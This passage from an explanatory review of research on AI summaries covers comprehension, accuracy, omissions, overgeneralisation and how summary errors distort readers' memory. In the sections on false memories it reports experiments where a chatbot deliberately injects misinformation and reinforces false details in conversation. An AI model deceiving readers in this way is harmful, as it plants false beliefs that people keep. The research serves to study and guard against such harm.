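People can ask a model questions as well as read its first answer. In *ReLay*, 50 people each asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract of a medical research review, then read a plain-language summary that GPT-5.2 wrote taking their questions into account. For comparison, they also read expert-written summaries of other reviews. The comprehension questions tested both recall and deeper understanding.

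The readers averaged 9.83 points with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. The effect size is d = 0.38, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the readers' individual differences. Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 did the same. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised scores on the personalised ones. But scores jumped at the switch to personalised summaries and did not rise steadily before it, which makes practice a less likely explanation. Another 33 people dropped out before the end, so the result comes from the more patient participants.

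This gain should not count as support for AI summaries in general. *ReLay* cites an earlier evaluation by Guo and colleagues (2025), in which readers liked AI and human plain-language summaries about equally but understood the human ones better. The questions may explain why the two results differ, either because the summary then explained what the reader wanted to know or because asking made people think before they read. *ReLay* can't distinguish between these explanations without a group that asked questions and then read the expert summary.

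The readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, including clarity and apparent faithfulness to the research. But a reader's ratings were unrelated to how much they understood, so a high rating is almost no evidence that the reader understood the summary.

Personalisation had drawbacks. The researchers had five models write further summaries, some generic and some fitted to a reader's profile, and used GPT-5.2 to check them. One check compared the explanations a model had added, such as the meaning of a medical term, with five excerpts from the medical literature. The excerpts supported 64% of these explanations in GPT-5.2's own generic summaries, but only 51% when the model also received facts about the reader. An explanation without support in five excerpts may still be true, but support fell in all five models. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, 6.5%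 of summaries introduced or reinforced a biased view of some group when the reader's profile was a first-person life story. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced no such summaries.

The participants in the comprehension test did not read these profile-based summaries, so the gain and the costs come from different texts. But the summaries they did read show signs of a similar problem. Five people scored clearly lower with the personalised version, and some of their chats had drifted into speculation or away from the main findings. A summary that follows the reader's questions may also miss what the reader didn't think to ask.

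### Using a model and a search engine together

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tested whether people can keep the benefits of both ChatGPT and a search engine. They randomly assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to three groups of 32. One group used only ChatGPT, another used only Bing without any AI answers, and the third could switch between the two. The students had up to 20 minutes for a work problem about after-sales service rules in online shopping, with conflicting or incomplete information, and then up to 10 minutes for a similar problem. A camera tracked their eye movements, and raters who didn't know which group each student was in scored the answers.

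| Measure | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on both problems (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who copied AI output directly | 43.8% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Trust in the tool's help (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Score on the first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
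| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

On the second problem, students with both tools did better than those with only ChatGPT (d of about 1.3) and those with only Bing (d of about 0.7). They took 2.6 minutes longer than the ChatGPT group and 2.3 minutes less than the Bing group. The group that trusted its tool most had the lowest average score, although trust did not predict individual students' scores.

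The 4.7-point gap between ChatGPT alone and Bing alone was not statistically significant. It is in the same direction as Melumad and Yun's results, but groups of 32 are too small to confirm them.

The scoring also favoured students who could open web pages. Raters gave marks for the quality of sources as well as for accuracy and argument, and the ChatGPT group could see only the sources the chatbot displayed. This also limits what can be concluded from the eye-tracking, since students couldn't look at sources they weren't shown. Students could use their assigned tools on both problems, so the scores measure how well they worked with the tools, not what they had learned. Students with both tools might have done no better than the others if tested without a computer.

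Ma and colleagues told all three groups to check claims and revise their answers where necessary. In the group with both tools, 78% compared sources or tried to. Melumad and Yun's participants got links without that instruction, and about a quarter opened one. The tasks and people differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that giving people a reason to check sources increases checking much more than giving them access does.

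### An hour and eight reports

Experiments that compare AI with web search also tend to make web search look better than it is in everyday use. Someone who has to write advice will open a few pages, but many everyday searches end on the results page. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis that found up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website. Some of those searchers had probably found what they needed in an AI answer. Others would only have glanced at the headlines anyway, and for them a synthesis may well be the most thorough thing they read on the subject.

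A model may also lead people to more sources. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found in browsing records that people who take up language models go on to visit a wider range of websites, often combining the model with ordinary search. People may take up a model just when they start a new project, which would widen their browsing anyway, and visiting a website doesn't mean reading it. Still, the finding counts against the idea that a synthesis usually ends a person's curiosity.

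Whether wider coverage makes up for shallower reading depends on how much there is to read and what the reader needs it for. Suppose a town council's adviser has one hour and eight reports of 7,500 words each. At 250 words a minute, each report takes half an hour, so the adviser can read only two. Reading 500-word summaries of all eight would take 16 minutes.

Suppose that after reading a report in full, the adviser can answer 80% of factual questions about it and 60% of questions that require inference, such as whether the flood basin would cope with an all-night storm. After reading only a summary, they can answer 50% of the factual questions and 15% of the inference questions, and after reading neither, they can answer none.

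| How the adviser spends the hour | Factual questions on all eight reports | Inference questions on all eight reports | Inference questions on the flood report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood report and one other in full (60 minutes) | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Eight summaries (16 minutes) | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Eight summaries, then the flood report in full (46 minutes) | 54% | 21% | 60% |

For facts from across the pile, summaries win easily. For inference across the pile they only tie, and if the council is going to discuss nothing but the flood report, relying on its summary is a bad mistake. The general rule is that summaries alone beat full reading when

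(share answerable from a summary) / (share answerable from the full report) > (reports one can read in full) / (reports in the pile).

Here the right-hand side is 2/8, or 0.25. The left-hand side is 0.63 for facts, so summaries win, and 0.25 for inference, so the two methods tie. With only two reports in the pile, the right-hand side would be 1, and summaries could win only by teaching more than the reports. In Etkin and colleagues' experiment the ratio was about 0.9, but the texts were short exam passages.

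Reading the summaries first and then one full report is at least as good as the other plans in every column, and leaves 14 minutes to spare. But an adviser who picks the wrong report to read in full will be able to answer only 15% of the inference questions about the basin. The plan also works only if the adviser opens a report. After 16 minutes they will know something about everything on the agenda, and most of Melumad and Yun's participants stopped at that point.

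## How accurate are AI summaries, and what do they leave out?

An adviser who reads eight summaries and then one full report is trusting the summaries to be right. They can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose the consultants' flood report contains this invented sentence:

> In the three moderate storms since 2019, the basin kept water out of Harle's shops.

| Error | What the summary might state | What went wrong |
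|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The basin, which cost £4 million, kept water out of Harle's shops in three moderate storms. | The source gives no price |
| Distorted content | The basin kept water out of Harle's shops in three severe storms. | "Moderate" has become "severe" |
| Overgeneralisation | Basins keep shops dry in moderate storms. | One town's record has become a general rule |
| Omission | Since 2019, the basin has kept water out of Harle's shops. | Nothing is false, but the reader doesn't learn how mild the storms were |

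The types overlap, because a summary that drops the limits of a finding often makes the finding sound more general than it was.

### Why omissions are hard to find

A reader can check a summary for invented content (often called hallucination) by searching the source for each statement. To find omissions, the reader has to go through the source, decide which facts matter and check whether the summary includes them, which is most of the work they were hoping to avoid. A reader without the source might still doubt an implausible price, but would have no sign that a two-hour limit had been left out.

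*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations of AI summaries of medical records. In 147 summaries of patients' charts, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The difference was much smaller in emergency department summaries by GPT-4, an older model. Of these, 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

Lin and colleagues built a tool that looks for omissions in AI summaries of patients' notes. They trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes clinicians would include in their own summaries. It flags any of those sentences that the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The number would be lower if both had to agree,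 and the tool may overlook a fact that matters only for an unusual patient.

Automated checks can miss omissions by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for a model that checked clinical notes in a working product. The instructions were not to flag missing information, so a note that left out an allergy could have passed.

Every summary has to leave something out, and whether that is an error depends on what the reader needs. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, express this as a formula:

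value = (how much of the source the reader can reconstruct × usability) / reading effort

Spitale and Germani predict that a summary's usability stays close to 1 while it still contains the conditions under which its claims hold, and falls sharply once they are gone. Shortening a summary therefore makes it more valuable up to a point, and then nearly worthless. That point depends on the question the summary is used to answer. One sentence about the flood basin may be enough for an adviser deciding whether to open the report. But if a colleague later finds that sentence in a shared folder and uses it to brief the council on all-night storms, the missing limit becomes a serious error. This remains a prediction because nobody has tracked AI summaries from their first use to their last.

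### From "was effective" to "is effective"

In the largest study of overgeneralisation, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. Six of the models systematically broadened the conclusions. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective", which turns a result about certain patients into a claim about patients in general.

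Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, if it was in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. One of the original abstracts reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the dose, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

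They also tried telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained generalised conclusions. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude. Across the study, it multiplied their odds by 1.9. Odds are the number of summaries with the problem divided by the number without it, so this doesn't mean such conclusions became nearly twice as common. For ChatGPT-4o, the share of summaries with the problem rose from 65% to 80%, an increase of less than a quarter, but the odds more than doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that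 mentioning inaccuracy works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this, and they tried only one wording.

Human experts overgeneralised less than AI in this study. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for other doctors. These were not significantly more general than the articles, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so they might have done worse than the experts.

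In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures wording and doesn't show that models exaggerate the size of an effect. One example supports him. An abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The study counts this as an overgeneralisation because the tense changed, though many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. Among the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equalled the number that moved from past to present tense. The study shows that models drop the cautious phrasing of scientific abstracts, but many of the cases it counts are much milder than the dulaglutide summary.

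All ten models are now out of date, but Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues looked for a possible cause in somewhat newer ones. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), they report that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated broadly worded scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such wording for reporting science, while the human participants disliked it. A model that treats "was" and "is" as nearly equivalent may be less likely to preserve that difference in a summary, but the researchers did not test whether these ratings affect the summaries the models write.

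### Newer models and longer documents

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., June 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included Chinese novels, research papers, sets of news articles and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but those by GPT and Claude as more coherent.

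Liu and colleagues found that human summaries of research papers were more faithful than AI summaries, and that the gap grew with the length of the paper. When they divided the papers into three groups by length, the gap on a five-point scale was 0.26 for the shortest group and 0.57 for the longest. It may be wider still for 100-page reports, though all of these documents were research papers.

Automated checks of individual claims gave similar results. For the EU legal texts, human summaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for support in the source, while the five models scored between 0.78 and 0.80. The models scored higher than people only on research papers summarised for the public. Human writers had added background that was not in the paper, and their scores recovered once the checks also accepted evidence from the web. Even the human summaries of legal texts scored only 0.85, which suggests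 that the checks are strict, so the gap between people and models is more informative than the scores themselves.

Liu and colleagues also had the five models write abstracts of the researchers' own, still unpublished paper, with instructions not to go beyond it. They found eight errors, at least one per model. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as closest to human quality, Claude gave the number of language measures as eight instead of seven, and Qwen attached a made-up range of figures to one of the methods. The abstracts were fluent and 100 to 200 words long, and someone who had not read the paper would have had no reason to doubt them.

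The human summaries took far more effort than most people can spare. For a second comparison, Liu and colleagues gave people up to two hours to write each new summary without AI, and the human lead in faithfulness widened. Asking the models to check and revise their own drafts only slightly reduced the share of comparisons that humans won on faithfulness, from 68% to 64%.

Newer models still overstate what sources establish. In November 2026, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gave six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked whether anyone had already studied them. Only the new papers had, and the models could not see those. When forced to answer yes or no, Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Most of the rest described related work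 as having already answered much of the question. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong.

When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers one at a time, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims. They could detect the problem but didn't do so while writing the answer. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. A user can therefore open a new conversation and ask the model to check an important claim against the full source.

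### Answers built from several sources

Zyskind's models wrote syntheses, which offer more opportunities for error because a model can also mix up its sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested short syntheses in a search engine for social scientists. For each of ten searches, two models each summarised the top five results in at most five sentences, and three researchers compared the text with the titles, abstracts and keywords the models had received. They judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten syntheses and two of Llama 4 Scout's ten correct, and most of the others partly correct.

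| Error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or unsupported description of content | 3 | 3 |
| Guess about how a result relates to the search | 3 | 0 |
| Search result left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Formatting or language problem | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |

Ten searches are too few to rank the two models, and both are small and dated. But the error categories are useful to anyone checking a synthesis, particularly wrong study numbers, which lead readers to the wrong source.

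Schott and colleagues then had 30 social scientists and students search for ten minutes with GPT-4o mini's syntheses and ten minutes without. Average workload was lower with the syntheses (23.7 against 28.9 on a 100-point scale), and usefulness, satisfaction and confidence were slightly higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Fifteen participants preferred the version with syntheses, eight preferred the one without and seven had no preference. Participants had to expand a synthesis to see all of it, and on average they did so less than once per search. The study did not measure whether they chose better sources or noticed errors.

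In a much larger check, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 20% contained major factual errors.

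Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because the assistants compete with them for audiences. The study also did not assess human-written news in the same way. The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, when 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

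Links help only if the linked page supports the claim. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with references. More than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but depending on the model, only 39% to 77% of the cited pages supported the sentence that cited them. Seeing that a linked page is on the right topic is therefore not enough to check the claim.

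### Summaries for doctors

Asking for particular facts seems to work much better than asking for accuracy. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials for hospital doctors. They checked summaries of 96 trials, counting an item as inaccurate if the summary omitted it or got it wrong. When the prompt just asked for a summary of the abstract, 44.8% gave the correct number of participants. When it listed the items to include and told the model not to fill gaps, 85.4% did. Accuracy on whether participants and researchers knew who was getting which treatment rose from 59.7% to 92.2%.

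Many of the failures with the simple prompt were probably omissions, which a user can prevent by naming the item in the prompt. For example, the adviser could ask for the conditions under which the basin fails. This works only for facts the reader knows to ask for.

In a later check of 30 summaries, Zorcic and colleagues found false or unsupported statements about the comparison treatment in 6.7%, and about the number of participants and the main outcome in 3.3% each. They found none about the other four items. That is a good result for older, cheap models, but each summary covered an abstract of a few hundred words, and the check did not count missing items as errors. A clinician also reviewed every summary before the newsletter went out.

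Comparisons with human experts in medicine are more favourable to AI than those by Liu and by Peters and Chin-Yee. In a study cited by Spitale and Germani, ten physicians compared experts' summaries of clinical texts with summaries from the best specially adapted models. They judged the models' summaries to be as good in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of a medical consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries. It involved few summaries and few experts, and its authors warn that the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the models and experts are equivalent.

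Spitale and Germani think the task explains why the results differ. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's record can supply much of the missing context from their own training. Readers of a research finding usually can't guess which patients, doses or conditions it applied to, so leaving out those details does more harm.

### The chance of at least one error

Even a low error rate per claim adds up. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims and each has an independent 3% chance of being distorted. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times, so the chance of at least one distortion is

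1 − 0.97^40 ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

On average, such a summary contains 1.2 distorted claims. A summary with only ten claims would have a 26% chance of at least one distortion, but it would also leave out more. The same arithmetic applies to human summarisers, with their own error rate.

Errors tend to cluster, which the assumption of independence ignores. A model that misreads a table may get every claim based on it wrong, and some documents are harder than others. Suppose four documents in five are easy, with a 1% error rate per claim, and the fifth is hard, with an 11% rate. The average is still 3%, but the chance of at least one distortion is now 33% for an easy document and 99% for a hard one, or 46% overall. In the extreme case, 3% of summaries get every claim wrong and the rest contain no errors.

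Clustering lowers the risk of errors for someone who reads many summaries of easy documents and raises it for someone who relies on the summary of one hard report. It also means that, unlike with independent errors, finding one error in a summary makes others more likely. One error is therefore a good reason to go back to the original.

The calculation also weights all claims equally and covers only those that appear in the summary. A flood summary with 40 correct claims would count as error-free even if it left out the two-hour limit.

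## Do readers notice errors in a summary, or remember them as fact?

An error in a summary does little harm if the reader catches it. Someone who has read only the summary of the flood report is unlikely to catch it, because "three severe storms" looks as plausible as "three moderate storms". Readers of the full report should do better because they can compare the summary with what they remember, although reading the summary can change that memory.

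### The misinformation effect

People who receive false information about an event they witnessed often remember the false details as part of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes the usual experiment, in which participants watch a video or a staged crime, later read or hear something false about it, and then answer questions about what they saw.

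The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues established the effect in the 1970s. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts two of their studies. In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with a milder verb such as "hit". People who heard "smashed" gave higher speeds, and a week later they were more likely to remember broken glass, although there had been none. In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed slides of an accident at a junction, then misled some viewers about whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign (the American "give way"). The false information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the slides.

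Flam reports in *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that Loftus attributes such errors to the brain building memories from pieces it acquired at different times. But a wrong answer can also have simpler causes. A witness who never noticed the sign may rely on the written account because they have nothing else, and one who remembers a stop sign may trust the written account more than their own memory. A warning is most likely to help the witness who still remembers the stop sign.

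### A stop sign becomes a yield sign

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, updated the 1978 experiment for AI summaries. They first examined what errors models make when summarising two short animated clips. In both clips, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to write at least 300 factual, neutral words and invent nothing. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision.

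According to SmarterArticles, every video summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and 60% added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. These rates come from two clips and one prompt, and describing a video is a different task from condensing a report, so they are weak evidence of how often document summaries contain errors or omissions.

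In the second part, people watched one of the clips, returned 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 two-option questions. Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among people whose summary matched the video, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary was misleading. Participants had not forgotten the whole scene, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night.

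Sim and colleagues made the misleading summaries by editing AI summaries. They replaced the sentences about details that differed between the clips with AI-written sentences from other outputs, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one specific, plausible error. The models' most striking error was leaving out the collision, and the experiment doesn't show whether reading such a summary would make people forget it. They might well notice the omission, because the collision is the only thing that happens in the clip.

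The gap of 39 percentage points also overstates the damage, because the comparison group had just read the right answer. If people who read no summary would have scored 70%, for example, the accurate summary would have added 14 points and the misleading one would have taken away 25. A score near 50% on a question with two options could mean that everyone was guessing, or that nearly half remembered the right sign while the rest were sure of the wrong one.

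Participants read the summary shortly before the test. Loftus and her colleagues found that false information distorted memory most at that point. Advisers who refresh their memory of a report on the way to a meeting also read the summary shortly before they need to recall the report.

### Articles instead of videos

Applying this result to documents is an inference. The risk could be lower with documents because a reader can usually reopen a report, whereas a witness can rarely watch an accident again. It could also be higher. Readers in Zimny's experiment forgot exact wording within 40 minutes, so a switch from "moderate" to "severe" might be harder to notice than a different road sign.

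*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used articles instead of videos. The team, mainly from the MIT Media Lab and including Loftus, had 180 people in five groups of 36 read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, two groups read an AI summary of their article, two discussed the article with a chatbot and one did neither. GPT-4o kept to the facts for one summary group and one chatbot group, and mixed in false points for the other two. Participants then saw ten key points from the article and five points of misinformation. They judged whether each had appeared in the article and rated their confidence.

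People who had talked to a misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points. They were also less confident about the real points they remembered than people who had read an honest summary or talked to an honest chatbot.

The result for summaries is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the increase as slight and not statistically significant. With 36 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups is significant only if they differ by at least about 0.47 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

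A larger experiment gives better evidence that errors in a static text can affect memory of an earlier one. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired readers' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. So the misinformation effect probably extends to documents, though these were short and nobody has run the experiment with a 100-page report.

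Participants in all these experiments had seen the video or read an accurate text before they met the error, but many people who use summaries haven't read the original. They have no earlier memory for the summary to change, and they learn a false detail in the same way as a true one. If people who know the original miss errors, readers who have only the summary are unlikely to catch them.

### Why a conversation did more harm

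An earlier experiment helps explain why the misleading chatbot did more damage than the misleading summary. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked some of them misleading questions. One question mentioned the robbers' car, although the video showed no car. A language-model chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey with misleading questions, and more than three times as many as when people were asked no misleading questions. The number of false memories the chatbot produced had not fallen a week later.

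The survey only asked the questions, whereas the chatbot also responded to the answers. In one exchange that Chan and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot confirmed that there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, repeating the false detail and adding to it. The researchers suggest that encountering a detail several times in different contexts makes its source harder to remember.

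A chatbot can also attach a false claim to something the reader has just mentioned. An unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, gives an example from the 2025 study. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government grants for shop security were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy, so anyone who answered would be reasoning from the rumour.

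Craik and Lockhart proposed that thinking about meaning makes memories last. If so, that should hold for false statements too, and the discussion that helps a student learn from a reliable chatbot may also help them remember an error. But a conversation tends to take longer than a summary and mention a point more often, and these experiments can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of repetition. The chatbot in the 2025 study was also deliberately misleading, and a model that makes an accidental error may mention it only once.

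### Labels and general scepticism

In the experiment by Sim and colleagues, some participants believed that an AI had written the summary, and others believed that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither this belief nor their trust in AI or familiarity with it made a difference to how often they accepted the error.

Other experiments suggest that distrusting AI in general gives little protection. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, and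 a disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the specific false content afterwards did help.

*First Impressions* (2026), a study of people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews, suggests that readers may not check a summary because they believe they have already discounted it. Participants said they trusted the reviews more and sided with them when the two conflicted. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way.

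Readers who see an AI label know that something in the text might be wrong, but not what. An adviser who knows that AI wrote the flood summary still can't tell whether to doubt the price, the date or the number of storms.

### Errors that readers could see on the page

Memory is less of an obstacle if readers can find the error in the text in front of them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals, most of whom regularly did analytical work, 15 reasoning problems with answers by GPT-5. They asked the participants to decide whether each answer was correct. Eight answers were correct, but in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the last line contradicted what came before it.

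The researchers divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long. They estimated that people caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. How often people accepted an answer is also useful to know, because someone who accepts every answer will score well on the correct ones without checking anything.

| Length of the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
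|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

With short answers, people accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones, so their acceptance didn't indicate whether a conclusion was right. The difference was large only with medium-length answers. Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

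The apparent advantage of medium answers is too uncertain to act on. The plausible range for the share of errors caught is 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones, so the two overlap. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three per length, so one unusually obvious contradiction could have produced the higher rate for medium answers. Friedman and colleagues also did not write short and long versions of the same answer, so differences between the problems, rather than length, may explain the result. Even their long answers were shorter than a typical one-page summary.

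There is stronger evidence that people often accepted a model's wrong answers even when the page contained everything they needed to reject them. This is called overreliance. Most errors in summaries are harder to catch because they don't make the summary contradict itself, as when it describes moderate storms as severe.

### Does smooth writing hide errors?

A common explanation for such failures is fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Easy sentences can feel familiar, and people may mistake that feeling for a sign that the content is true. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for human writing, because writers who are careless with facts are often careless with prose too. But a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether or not its facts are right, so readers can't rely on clumsy prose as a sign of errors.

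The explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments above isolates the effect of fluency. Sim and colleagues compared accurate with misleading summaries, both in AI-written prose. The MIT experiment compared summaries with conversations. Friedman and colleagues mention fluency as a risk but studied length and correctness. Experiments with labels change who readers think wrote the text, but not the text itself.

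People may also accept a false claim because the text gives reasons for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. If both kinds were equally easy to read, smooth writing can't explain the difference.

A proper test would put the same error into a smooth and a clumsy version of one summary, include accurate versions of both, and ask readers to mark anything they doubted. If fluency works as a cue to truth, readers of the smooth version should doubt fewer claims, whether true or false. But smooth prose could also make errors easier to find, because a reader with attention to spare may notice an odd figure.

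### What a human check can catch

Organisations that use AI summaries often keep a "human in the loop" to correct them. Sim and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes can distort that person's memory. Suppose an official is approving the AI-written minutes of a council meeting they attended. If they read the draft before recalling the meeting, part of what they remember may come from the draft. A colleague who was also there and reads the same draft is not an independent check, since both may now remember the same error.

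Judging by plausibility works poorly too, partly because most claims in a decent summary are true. Take the earlier example of a summary with 40 claims, of which 1.2 are wrong on average. Suppose a reader judges these claims as well as Friedman's participants judged medium-length answers, rejecting 54% of the wrong ones and 19% of the right ones. The reader would doubt about eight claims, and on average

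1.2 × 0.54 ≈ 0.65 of them would be wrong, and 38.8 × 0.19 ≈ 7.4 would be right.

The reader would have about eleven false alarms for every real error. If the reader checked every doubtful claim against the source and corrected the errors, the chance that the summary still contained an error would fall from 70% to about 43%. The rates come from a small experiment with reasoning problems, so these figures are only illustrative, but doubt alone is an inefficient way to find rare errors.

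Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested two more specific safeguards: asking people to actively look for errors in the AI-generated report, and showing them the body-camera footage. They call the safeguards largely effective in their paper, but describe the protection as partial in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). People who watch the footage see the source again, so they don't have to rely on memory. The people who looked for errors had read an accurate account the day before, unlike a reader who knows only the summary.

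For a long report, the relevant page is the equivalent of the footage. An adviser could pick the ten claims that the council's decision depends on and compare each with the page it came from. Reading ten pages would take about 16 minutes, plus the time to find them if the summary has no page numbers. The adviser would probably discover that the storms in Harle were moderate, but would learn about the basin's two-hour limit only if it were on one of those pages.

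## Can an accurate summary still change a reader's opinion?

Suppose the consultants' flood report also contains these invented findings. Four storms flooded Mill Street in ten years and did £2 million of damage. The basin would have prevented the first three floods. The fourth storm lasted all night, would have overwhelmed the basin and did £1.5 million of the damage. The basin would cost £6 million. Wider drains would have prevented all four floods and would cost £9 million. The adviser could receive either of these summaries:

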